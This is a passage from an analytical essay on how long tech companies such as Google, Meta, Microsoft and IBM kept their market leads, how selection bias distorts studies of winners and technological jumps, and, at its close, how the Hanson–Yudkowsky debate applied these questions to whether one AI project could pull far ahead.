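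Google responded by putting AI into its own search engine. In 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, which are written summaries that appear above the usual links. By February 2026 they appeared on about 48% of the searches in one count, and Colorlib puts their users at 2.5 billion. AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions as they would in a chatbot, has 1 billion users. Google could reach these people quickly because they were already using its search engine. Microsoft had the same advantage when it replaced MS-DOS with Windows.

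Websites have more immediate reason to worry. According to Searchlab, 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click on any result. Some of those searches were only for the weather or the spelling of a word, so AI summaries explain only part of the figure. But when a summary answers the question, the user stays on Google instead of visiting a website.

Neither Bing nor the courts have noticeably reduced Google's share. AI chat is the most serious challenge yet because it gives people another way to get answers, just as phones let them get online without Windows. But Google has adopted the new technology much faster than Microsoft's rivals moved to Windows in the 1990s, and its advertising revenue was still growing in 2025. Judge Mehta took competition from AI into account when he chose milder remedies than the government wanted.

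### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook kept its lead partly by buying other companies. In April 2012 it agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app with about 30 million users and 13 employees. Instagram was built for phones, while Facebook had started as a website and still earned almost nothing from its mobile users. In 2014 Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million users.

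Regulators let both purchases go ahead. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American competition law, sued to reverse them. It argued that Facebook had bought companies that might otherwise have replaced it. Its evidence included a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

Instagram threatened Facebook the way Facebook had threatened MySpace. People could start using it without leaving Facebook, it was better suited to the smartphones they were starting to buy, and their friends could move a few at a time. WhatsApp already had most of what a social network needs, because it could find a person's contacts in their phone's address book. Either might have stayed small without Facebook's money and engineers, so nobody can say how much competition Facebook removed by buying them.

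The purchases also make it harder to say how long Facebook's lead has lasted. Facebook itself grew from 845 million monthly users at the end of 2011 to about 3.07 billion at the end of 2023, when Meta stopped publishing the figure. Younger users in many countries preferred Instagram, whose growth would have looked like a rival catching up if Facebook hadn't owned it. Instead, that growth strengthened Facebook.

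### TikTok and videos from strangers

TikTok, a video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, was the first new rival to threaten Facebook's lead after these purchases. It merged with Musical.ly, a similar app popular with American teenagers, in August 2018 and announced a billion monthly users in September 2021. Facebook had taken eight years to reach that number.

TikTok grew so quickly partly because new users could enjoy it on the first evening even if all their friends stayed on Facebook. It shows each person short videos, mostly by strangers, and selects more based on what that person watches. If a new user watches three cooking videos to the end and skips two about football, TikTok soon shows more cooking videos.

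This weakened the network effect that had protected Facebook. TikTok also has a network effect, since more viewers attract more people who make videos, but it doesn't depend on who a person's friends are. Rivals can also share this effect more easily, because someone who films a dance can post the video on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube within a few minutes, and the audience can use all three.

Meta copied TikTok's short-video format with Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. It could show Reels to its billions of existing users instead of building a new audience. It also filled more of its feeds with posts from strangers, which helped it compete but made its services less like the social network it had originally built.

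### FTC v. Meta

The FTC's case depended on whether TikTok belonged in the same market as Facebook. The FTC defined a market for "personal social networking services", which people use to keep up with friends and family. That market included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, but left out TikTok and YouTube.

The choice of market can turn a modest share into a monopoly. Suppose a woman spends 40 minutes a day on Meta's applications, 10 on Snapchat, 30 on TikTok and 40 on YouTube. Meta has 80% of her time in the FTC's market (40 of 50 minutes), but only 33% if all four companies count (40 of 120).

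In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that it competed in the same market as TikTok and YouTube and did not have a monopoly. He noted that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Much of the rest went to videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offered.

He also looked at what people did when they could not use one of these services. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, people spent more time on Facebook and Instagram. During a Meta outage in 2021, many users went to TikTok and YouTube. An economist working for Meta had paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and recorded which apps they used instead. This evidence suggested that people treated the services as substitutes.

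Such evidence can overstate competition. Most passengers find another way to travel when a railway closes for a day, but that doesn't mean they would stop taking the train if the fare rose by 5%. A company can still have a monopoly if people put up with a slightly worse service because they have nowhere else to see their relatives' photographs. But people spent little time on friends' posts, which is strong evidence that keeping up with friends was no longer the main reason they used these applications.

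In January 2026, the FTC appealed its failed case against Meta. Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* quotes an FTC official who said that Meta had stayed dominant by buying its biggest competitive threats. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reports the FTC's argument that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued in 2020, not when the case went to trial in 2025.

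Meta replied in August 2026 that the judge had been right to consider present competition. It told the court that friends' posts had fallen below 15% of posts in Facebook's news feed and below 5% in Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports. In October the FTC was still asking the court to restore its case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

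The FTC's argument about timing matters for judging how long Facebook's lead lasted. TikTok was far smaller in 2018 than in 2025. If Facebook had a monopoly until 2018, the monopoly lasted about a decade from the time Facebook passed MySpace. The judge's ruling does not contradict this, because he decided only whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial.

TikTok did more to limit Facebook's lead than the courts did. The lawsuit took five years to reach a ruling, and Meta kept both of its purchases. TikTok forced Meta to compete for people's time with a service they could use even if their friends hadn't joined. Meta's advertising revenue still reached $196 billion in 2025, more than fifty times its total revenue in 2011.

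## Did dominance in one market carry over into others?

Dominance in one market has carried over into others only some of the time, even though a leading company's money, engineers, famous name and millions of customers should make a new market easier to enter than it is for a newcomer. Microsoft built a huge cloud business but lost billions on phones. Google put its software on most of the world's smartphones but could not build a lasting social network. Meta succeeded with Instagram and WhatsApp, which it bought, but its own ventures outside social networking have mostly failed or lost money.

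### When the old business gets in the way

Economies of scope exist when one company can run two businesses better or more cheaply than two companies could. Unilever, for example, sells both ice cream and deodorant through one distribution channel. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, studied the reverse, diseconomies of scope, in which each business makes the other harder to run. They asked why IBM lost its lead in personal computers and why Microsoft missed most of the new business on the Internet, although both companies were well managed, had skilled engineers and invested heavily once they saw the opportunity.

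Their explanation is that some assets belong to the whole company and cannot be duplicated. A company can build a second factory, but it has only one reputation. Sharing that reputation across markets can be a problem if customers in the old market value caution and those in the new market value speed.

Suppose the old business earns $100 million a year if people see the company as careful, and $80 million if they see it as fast. The new business earns $5 million with the careful reputation and $20 million with the fast one. Two separate companies could earn $120 million between them. A single company running both businesses earns $105 million if it is seen as careful and $100 million if it is seen as fast. It does best by keeping its careful reputation, although its new business then earns a quarter of what an independent rival would.

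The managers of the two businesses will also fight over the shared asset, which takes up senior managers' time. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that no bonus scheme can fully prevent the fighting, because head office cannot measure everything each manager does for the company as a whole.

This differs from the common explanation that leaders become complacent, and from cannibalisation, in which a company holds back a new product because it would take sales from an old one. IBM's trouble started before PCs took significant business from its large computers.

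### IBM's PC division

IBM's main business was mainframes, the large computers that ran airline bookings and banks' cash machines. In 1980 its chief executive let a group in Florida develop a PC outside the company's usual rules. Senior managers could object, but they had to travel to headquarters, perhaps the next day, to defend their objections, and none did over the following year. The group had less than a year to design the PC. It sold the machine through Sears and ComputerLand shops instead of relying on IBM's own sales force.

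At first, IBM's name helped the PC greatly because it attracted both business customers and developers. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion a year, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

PC makers competed by bringing out new machines quickly, and some of these were bound to fail. IBM's PCjr, a home computer with a much-ridiculed keyboard, sold badly in 1984, and a later model had faulty hard drives. A small company might have recovered easily from such mistakes, but IBM's other divisions feared that the failures would make customers doubt its mainframes. IBM's salespeople also complained that they earned no commission when a customer bought a PC from Sears.

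IBM ended the PC division's independence in stages. In 1983 the division's head stopped reporting directly to the chief executive, and in January 1985 another division took over sales to shops. New PCs then had to go through IBM's normal reviews, and they came out later than competing machines and cost more. Compaq released the first PC with Intel's 80386 processor, ahead of IBM.

IBM then redesigned its PC as the PS/2, with a proprietary connection that did not accept customers' existing expansion cards. Its mainframe managers liked this connection because it would help PCs use data stored on large computers, but few PC buyers needed that yet. In 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and several other companies agreed on a rival design that worked with the old cards, and IBM no longer set the standard for PCs.

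Bresnahan and colleagues think IBM was certain to lose its lead once its PC division lost its independence. This is hard to prove, because IBM's PCs still sold well in 1985 and 1986, and an independent division might also have lost to cheaper clones. Conflict within IBM explains the company's slow response better than it explains the strength of its competitors.

### Microsoft's Internet division

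Microsoft had a similar conflict ten years later. In April 1994 its senior managers rejected a proposal to make a browser. They expected to earn more from MSN, a closed online service the company was developing. Bill Gates changed his mind in the spring of 1995, after an evening spent exploring the Web, and Microsoft later created a separate Internet division that grew to about 4,500 people.

The Internet and Windows divisions needed different things from Internet Explorer. To compete with Netscape, the Internet division wanted Explorer to run on Macintoshes and older versions of Windows. The Windows division wanted it to run only on Windows 95, so that people would have a reason to upgrade. The divisions also disagreed about applications that ran inside the browser. If Explorer supported these applications on every kind of computer, it would threaten Windows as Netscape did.

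MSN suffered as well. To win AOL over to Explorer, Microsoft had to give up MSN's special treatment on the Windows desktop, and many MSN employees left during the next year.

While Netscape was a serious threat, Microsoft's leaders usually settled these disputes in Explorer's favour. Once Explorer was winning, they put the Windows division in charge of it. Several of the people who had led the Internet effort eventually quit. Microsoft kept its lead in browsers for years but had little success in online shopping, search or social networks.

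Bresnahan and colleagues do not call this decision a mistake, because Microsoft was protecting the enormous profits of Windows and Office. They think an independent Internet division could have captured much of the new business. That view relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1997 knew which Internet companies would succeed. The government's lawsuit may also have made Microsoft more cautious.

### Microsoft in phones, search and the cloud

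Microsoft failed in phones despite starting early. It released software for mobile devices in 2000, seven years before the iPhone. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse* argues that every company had to start again on phones, which used touch screens and different processors. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, also delayed Office for Apple's mobile devices until a touch version was ready for Windows. He was using Office to help Windows, as Microsoft had done with Internet Explorer.

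Microsoft introduced a redesigned phone operating system, Windows Phone, in 2010. Developers were already writing apps for the iPhone and Android, so the applications barrier that protected Windows on PCs worked against Microsoft on phones. In 2014 Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business for more than $7 billion.

About a year later, Microsoft (2015) wrote off $7.5 billion of assets connected with the purchase. It also cut 7,800 jobs, mostly in phones, according to eWeek's *$7.5 Billion Nokia Write-Down Slashes Microsoft’s Q4 Earnings* (2015). The write-off and restructuring costs turned what would have been a quarterly operating profit of $6.4 billion into a loss of $2.1 billion.

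Search was another expensive failure, though Microsoft did not give up on it. It launched Bing in 2009 to replace its earlier search engine. The division that ran Bing and MSN lost about $2.6 billion in the year to June 2011. Bing is the default in the browser that comes with Windows but has less than 5% of worldwide search. Microsoft's control of the operating system put Bing in front of many people, but most still used Google.

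Microsoft did much better in cloud computing. Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage over the Internet, so customers do not have to buy and run all their own machines. Amazon started its cloud service, AWS, in 2006, and Microsoft announced Azure in 2008. Microsoft reported that Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025. AWS took in about $116 billion over the same period.

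Microsoft already sold software to many of the businesses that might rent cloud computing, and it could offer them Azure along with Office. But Azure competed with the server software Microsoft sold them. Microsoft let Azure customers run Linux, a rival to Windows, and in 2014 it renamed the service from Windows Azure to Microsoft Azure. That year its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, also released Office for the iPad. Stratechery credits him with correcting the mistake of putting Windows first.

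Microsoft's 2015 accounts recorded the write-off on phones, but they also showed cloud sales to businesses, including online versions of Office, running at more than $8 billion a year. Microsoft's existing customers helped this business grow, but the company also had to stop using new products as a way to protect Windows.

### Google's Android, Chrome and Google+

Google bought Android in 2005 because it feared that Microsoft would dominate phones as it had dominated PCs, according to Stratechery. If that had happened, Microsoft could have made its search engine the default on most phones. Google copied much of the iPhone's touch interface and let phone makers use Android for free. Phone makers needed a rival to the iPhone, and Google could earn money from ads when people searched on Android phones.

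The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, and Android passed Windows in web use nine years later. Google had some internal conflict over Android. Stratechery argues that, for a few years, Google put Android's interests ahead of the whole company's.

Google launched Chrome in 2008 because most people still reached Google through Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Chrome was fast, and Google advertised it on its own home page. People could switch without waiting for anyone else, because most websites worked in either browser. Chrome passed Internet Explorer in StatCounter's worldwide figures in 2012 and later reached about two-thirds of browser use.

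Google launched the social network Google+ in 2011, promoted it across its websites and connected it to Gmail and YouTube. But a Google+ account was of little use to people whose friends kept posting on Facebook. In 2018 Google admitted that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the network to the public the next year.

### Meta's phone, currency and headsets

In April 2013 the phone maker HTC released a phone with Facebook's software on its home screen. The American carrier AT&T sold it for $99 with a contract, and cut the price to 99 cents about a month later. People could already use Facebook on any iPhone or Android phone, so they had little reason to buy a special one.

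Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency, in June 2019. It planned to back the currency with ordinary money and let people send it through Messenger and WhatsApp. Governments worried about a private currency that could reach more than two billion people, and partners including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal soon withdrew. The association behind the project, by then renamed Diem, sold its assets for about $182 million in January 2022 without launching a currency.

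Facebook's reputation also hurt Libra. Facebook had set up a separate association in Switzerland to run the currency, but regulators still saw it as a Facebook project, and the company's privacy scandals had made many of them distrustful. A start-up with the same plan would have attracted less suspicion, although it would also have had far fewer potential users.

Meta has spent much more on virtual reality. It bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026, according to Sims (2026), in *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*. Meta has cut hundreds of jobs in the division and stopped major development of Horizon Worlds, its main virtual-reality application.

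KultureGeek's *Meta Quest* (2026) reports that Reality Labs lost another $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026. It therefore spent more than $10 for each dollar it took in. Sales of Quest headsets fell, but sales of smart glasses with AI features grew strongly. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would release new virtual-reality devices only when it had made major advances.

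Meta could afford these losses because its advertising revenue that quarter was $63.1 billion, about fifteen times as much. Zuckerberg told investors that Reality Labs was "trending towards profitability", according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. But on the same day, Meta (2026) forecast that the division would lose $18–19 billion for the year. Reality Labs had lost about $12.7 billion in the first three quarters, so the forecast implied a loss of more than $5 billion in the fourth, the largest of the year.

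### What did the successes have in common?

The table compares these ventures on three possible advantages. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Venture | Could it reach existing customers? | Did the company control distribution? | Was it early? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft phones | Yes | No | Yes, but redesigned late | Failed |
| Bing | Yes | On Windows PCs | No | Small share |
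| Azure | Yes | Partly | Fairly | Succeeded |
| Android | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Succeeded |
| Chrome | Yes | Partly | No | Succeeded |
| Google+ | Yes | Yes | No | Closed |
| Facebook phone | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Libra | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Never launched |
| Meta headsets | Yes | Partly | Yes | Heavy losses |

The companies all had plenty of money and could reach existing customers, so neither advantage explains why some ventures succeeded and others failed. Money did let them keep trying after a failure. Microsoft could lose billions on phones and still invest in Azure, whereas a start-up with those losses would probably have gone bankrupt.

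Controlling distribution helps most when customers don't care much which product they use or cannot easily get another one. It was not enough for Google+ or Bing, because people cared which social network their friends used, and anyone with a Windows PC could open Google in a few seconds.

Early entry seems to matter most when network effects are strong. Android arrived while developers were still deciding which phones to write for, but Windows Phone came two years later and never attracted enough applications. Google+ launched after most people's friends had joined Facebook. Chrome could succeed fifteen years after Mosaic because each user could switch without waiting for others. Bing fits this pattern less well. People can also try a search engine on their own, but many were satisfied with Google or had never tried an alternative.

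The successful ventures also conflicted less with the old business, or had managers willing to put the new business first. Android and Chrome brought Google more searches. Azure threatened some of Microsoft's software sales, but Microsoft let it grow anyway. Bresnahan and colleagues make a similar point about Microsoft's successful move into games, which required few compromises from the Windows business.

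### Extending a monopoly or spending its profits

A company extends a monopoly when it uses control of one product to make people accept another. Spending the monopoly's profits is different, because any company with enough money could do the same.

Microsoft promoted Internet Explorer both by using its Windows monopoly and by paying for distribution. Computer makers needed Windows, so Microsoft could require them to include Explorer and press them to leave out Netscape. Most Internet access providers did not depend on Windows, so Microsoft had to pay them. Its deal with AOL was closer to extending a monopoly, because it gave AOL a place on the Windows desktop, which no rival could offer.

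Most of the later ventures relied on profits, so another rich company could have bought Nokia's phone business or spent billions developing headsets. Google's income from search advertising also let it give Android away. But Google later used its position in phones to protect search, by requiring phone makers that wanted its app store to install Google Search and Chrome as well. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for this and other restrictions on phone makers, and in 2022 a court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

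Profits are a weaker advantage than control of a product that everyone needs. They can pay for years of losses, but they don't give customers a reason to choose a company's new product. IBM recovered from its decline in the 1990s largely by selling services to businesses, where its reputation and sales force were useful again. Microsoft found new growth in cloud computing, where it also had many existing customers. But it did not dominate that market as it had PCs, and Amazon, which started as an online bookshop, was still ahead in 2025.

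## Are four famous winners a fair sample?

People know the histories of Microsoft, Google and Facebook because these companies won. Firms that took a similar lead and soon lost it are easier to forget, so a list of famous winners makes large, lasting leads look more common than they are. This is selection bias, a distortion caused by how cases get into a sample.

Suppose 64 firms each take the lead in a new market, and half of the remaining leaders lose their position every five years. After 20 years, four still lead. A historian who studies only those four will find that all of them led for two decades, although a new leader's chance of doing so was one in 16. If the four had ambitious founders, the historian may credit that ambition for their success, without knowing that the other 60 had ambitious founders too.

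Including losers such as MySpace, Lotus and AltaVista makes the sample a little fairer, but they all competed in markets where one firm eventually pulled far ahead. The sample still leaves out markets that never had a dominant firm.

The four cases also resemble each other. They are recent and mostly American, and they involve software and networks, which can grow unusually fast because programs cost almost nothing to copy. Google and Facebook also depended on the Internet, and most of their early users probably reached them from PCs running Windows. Four cases with so many causes in common provide less evidence than four unrelated ones. They can show that a huge lead is possible and how a firm might get one, but not how often firms do.

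### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts (2019) looked for jumps in a much wider range of technologies, from pyramids to particle accelerators. It collected about ninety suggestions, many of them through questions on Facebook and Quora or from personal contacts. It then looked for historical data on what each invention might have changed, and left out many suggestions because it found no data.

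This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers compared each new data point with a straight line or an exponential curve through the earlier points, whichever seemed to fit better. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had at least one jump. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have a jump, so some jumps may only reflect a badly fitting curve.

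Sixty-three events produced a jump of at least ten years' progress. Ten of these jumps were more than a hundred years' progress and clearly outside the earlier trend. The table lists these ten, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
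| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
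| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Temperature at which a material can conduct without resistance | 140 |

None of the ten was a computer product. The investigation did include two software trends, chess program ratings and the accuracy of image-labeling programs, and neither had a jump of ten years. The best chess program was four years ahead of the trend in 2008, and Grace noticed this only because the rest of the trend was so smooth.

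A huge jump did not reliably bring a lasting advantage either. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and it became a cable-laying ship. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. The next working cable came eight years later. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and its barrel needed frequent replacement. Microsoft and Facebook led their markets for years without any measured jump on this scale.

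Some jumps also came from steady progress that did not affect the record at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then became faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liner.

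### Why ten jumps are not a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens among all the cases where it could have happened. Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than a hundred years' progress. But the researchers chose trends in which someone already suspected a jump, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the base rate for similar technologies. It may also have missed some jumps in trends that it followed only briefly, which would make its figures too low.

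The choice of measures also affects the count. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, which is easier to increase sharply than the product's usefulness. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

Even in this sample, large, clear jumps made up only 14% of the progress in an average trend. The rest came from slower advances, or from jumps that were smaller or less certain. But Grace also found abrupt changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and lists a more random sample of trends as something still to study.

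### An informal list of 50 technologies

A commenter on a 2021 online debate about gradual progress posted a rough attempt at such a sample. It lists 50 technologies, including aluminium, condoms, roller coasters and radar. The compiler used the history of each to judge whether it had ever had a discontinuity and, if so, whether this was small, medium or big. The compiler answered "yes" for 19, "maybe" for 13 and "no" or "probably not" for 18. Twelve of the discontinuities were big, including one doubtful case, so the estimated share of technologies with a big discontinuity is 24%.

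Another participant found 24% reasonable but disputed several entries. The list counts the transistor as a possible big discontinuity because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at nearly the same rate after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Removing the transistor from the list lowers the estimate to 22%.

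The list also includes printing as a big discontinuity. The compiler thought Gutenberg benefited from Chinese methods that worked much better with an alphabet. A critic replied that Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's system for casting type had no Chinese precedent. This undermines the explanation but leaves open whether printing advanced suddenly. AI Impacts' data on books suggest that faster growth was the clearer effect, because the doubling time for output fell from 104 years to 43.

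Such judgements depend heavily on knowing the field. In cryptography, for example, the list records a medium discontinuity for the one-time pad, a code that uses each key only once. A reader thought the more important break came in 1976 with Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets strangers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening.

The compiler did not convert these advances into years of progress, so the 24% is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 32%. The 24% also covers a technology's whole history. If a technology has a 24% chance of a big discontinuity, spread evenly over 200 years, its chance in any one decade is about 1.4%.

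### Does the first firm keep the market?

Research on pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, shows how survival distorts a sample. Several earlier studies found that pioneers had an average market share of about 30%. But these studies used databases that left out failed firms, and they relied on companies to describe their own past. In one database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers.

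Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, relied where possible on articles and books from each market's early years. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description that would now better fit McDonald's. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and had full results for 36 of the categories. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it no longer sold the product under its original brand name.

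| Result by 1990 | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market | 11% | 53% |

Pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, so leaving out the failures nearly doubles the apparent reward for being first. The sample also favored pioneers, because Golder and Tellis chose seven of the 36 categories for their famous pioneers. All 36 categories were well established, so the sample leaves out pioneers of products that never caught on.

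Early leaders, the firms with the largest share when their markets began to grow, had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. The winners in computing had similar timing. IBM's PC, with its Microsoft operating system, came six years after the first personal computer from a company called MITS. Google opened four years after the World Wide Web Worm, and Facebook seven years after SixDegrees.

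The early leaders' results are less impressive than they look, because a firm is called an early leader only after it has succeeded. The same problem affects advice based on these firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail*, a follow-up to this research, credits lasting leaders with vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets. Vision is hard to recognise without knowing who won. If Friendster had beaten Facebook, the refusal of Friendster's founder to sell to Google might now be a famous example of vision.

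### Later research on pioneers

A failure rate of 47% is high only if other firms fail less often, and Golder and Tellis did not compare pioneers with all the firms that followed them. In a sample of American industrial markets that opened between the 1960s and 1980s, 66% of pioneers survived for ten years, compared with 48% of early followers. Part of this advantage came from the time pioneers spent without competitors. If survival is measured from the arrival of the first rival, the gap falls from 18 percentage points to seven.

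The advantage may also depend on how new the product is. *Order of market entry and survival risk in really new versus incremental innovation product-markets*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, found that pioneers survived more often than early followers when the product was a modest advance on existing ones. When the product was really new, the 55 pioneers in the sample survived no more often than the 101 early followers, although a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

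*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where newer technology gave later entrants a large benefit. Web search fits this pattern, since Google could design its engine to avoid the weaknesses of earlier ones. The study also found that pioneers did better where customers wanted variety and worse where quality mattered more.

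A later entrant may find a better way to present the product. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of freeze-dried coffee, where Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook Maxim, the first brand. Even a pioneer that keeps its customers may not earn more. According to *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, being first lowers an average business's profits in the long run, because higher costs outweigh the benefit of customers' preference for the pioneer.

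### How long leaders stay ahead

In the 16 post-war categories that Golder and Tellis studied, pioneers led for a median of five years, often while sales were still small. The average was 12 years because a few pioneers led for much longer. If every leader had the same chance of falling behind each year, a median of five years would imply an average of only about seven, so some leads are evidently much safer than others.

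Leaders of established markets can last for generations. Golder and Tellis cite a comparison by the magazine *Advertising Age* of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923. Sixty years later, 19 were still first, including Wrigley's chewing gum and Campbell's soup. These categories were unusually stable, so the figure is too high for markets in general. But Golder and Tellis also studied 17 recent consumer categories, chosen without looking for stable markets or famous pioneers, and found that 47% of early leaders were still ahead.

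Microsoft, Google and Facebook are therefore more unusual for their large market shares than for staying ahead. The early leaders in those 17 categories had an average share of 21%, while Windows had more than 90% of its market and Google had about 90% of worldwide search. These studies measure market leadership, not profits, so they don't show how long the leaders earned more than their rivals.

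### Sudden growth in French manufacturing

Firms can grow suddenly without being famous. *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2026) uses a French survey of nearly all manufacturers with at least 20 employees or €5 million in revenue. The survey records each firm's sales from 2010 to 2019 in about 4,500 product categories. In an average year, fewer than 5% of firms introduced more than 76% of the new products, and about three-quarters of firms introduced none.

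Laboratoire Science & Nature, a cosmetics maker, sold only a handful of products for decades. In the mid-2010s it found a way to use mineral-rich seawater in skincare, and soon had several times as many products, more staff and much higher revenue. Standard economic models of innovation assume that firms add products one at a time, so in those models a burst like this would almost never happen.

The researchers checked whether firms had merely relabelled their old products. A firm that reported ten new products earned about as much from each as a firm that reported one, so about ten times as much in total. If it had only relabelled old products, it should have earned much less from each. The pattern also remained in broader product categories, and among firms that added no factories and so were less likely to have bought another company.

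Gaining and losing products together explained 88% of the differences in firms' growth over five years, and losses accounted for more than half of that. This is good evidence against the idea that firms grow only by small, steady steps. It is weaker evidence about technology, because the survey counts a product as new if the firm did not sell it the year before. A shaving lotion maker that starts making shaving foam has a new product by this definition, even though other companies have sold foam for decades.

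Firms that had added many products in one burst were also no more likely than others to do so the next time they added any. In the researchers' model, a burst can make a firm large even if it is not especially good at innovating. A large firm may therefore owe its size to one good idea and have no special ability to find another.

### What the wider samples change

The French data make sudden growth look more normal than the four famous cases alone would suggest. Near-total control of a market looks rarer, since even successful early leaders usually held far less than half of their markets. The samples also give little reason to infer a technical leap from rapid growth, because a firm can grow quickly by selling many products that are new to it but already sold by others.

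None of these studies estimates the chance that a new leader will dominate its market for decades. To do that, researchers would have to list every market that opened in a given period, including the failures, identify the leader in each after a fixed number of years, and follow them all. Golder and Tellis came closest, but they chose more than half of their 36 main categories from markets with long-lived leaders or famous pioneers.

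## What have people drawn from these cases about AI?

Writers on AI have argued since 2008 over whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. They rarely use the Internet, Microsoft, Google or Facebook as evidence, and the companies come up mostly in passing or in readers' comments. Their main examples are the evolution of humans, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and chess programs. But they disagree about the same things that mattered in the computing cases: how lumpy innovation is (whether most of its value comes from a few large advances), how quickly rivals copy it, and whether a lead makes the next gain easier.

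### An imaginary toolmaker and a real one

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about this. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Hanson began in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers make tools that help them make better tools and keep the best ones to themselves. They plan to stay hidden until their costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

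The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve each other. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, linked text and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought human brains took over and Engelbart didn't because they differed in how quickly their output made them more capable.

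Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose two firms each have an even chance of getting any choice right. If a single choice is worth 100 points, then half the time one firm will be 100 points ahead. If a hundred choices are worth one point each, the gap will rarely be more than about 14 points. Leaks and shared standards also keep competitors close, as they did among the companies that built the Internet.

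### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion held that the first movers in the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs ever better AI, would soon control a larger part of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against.

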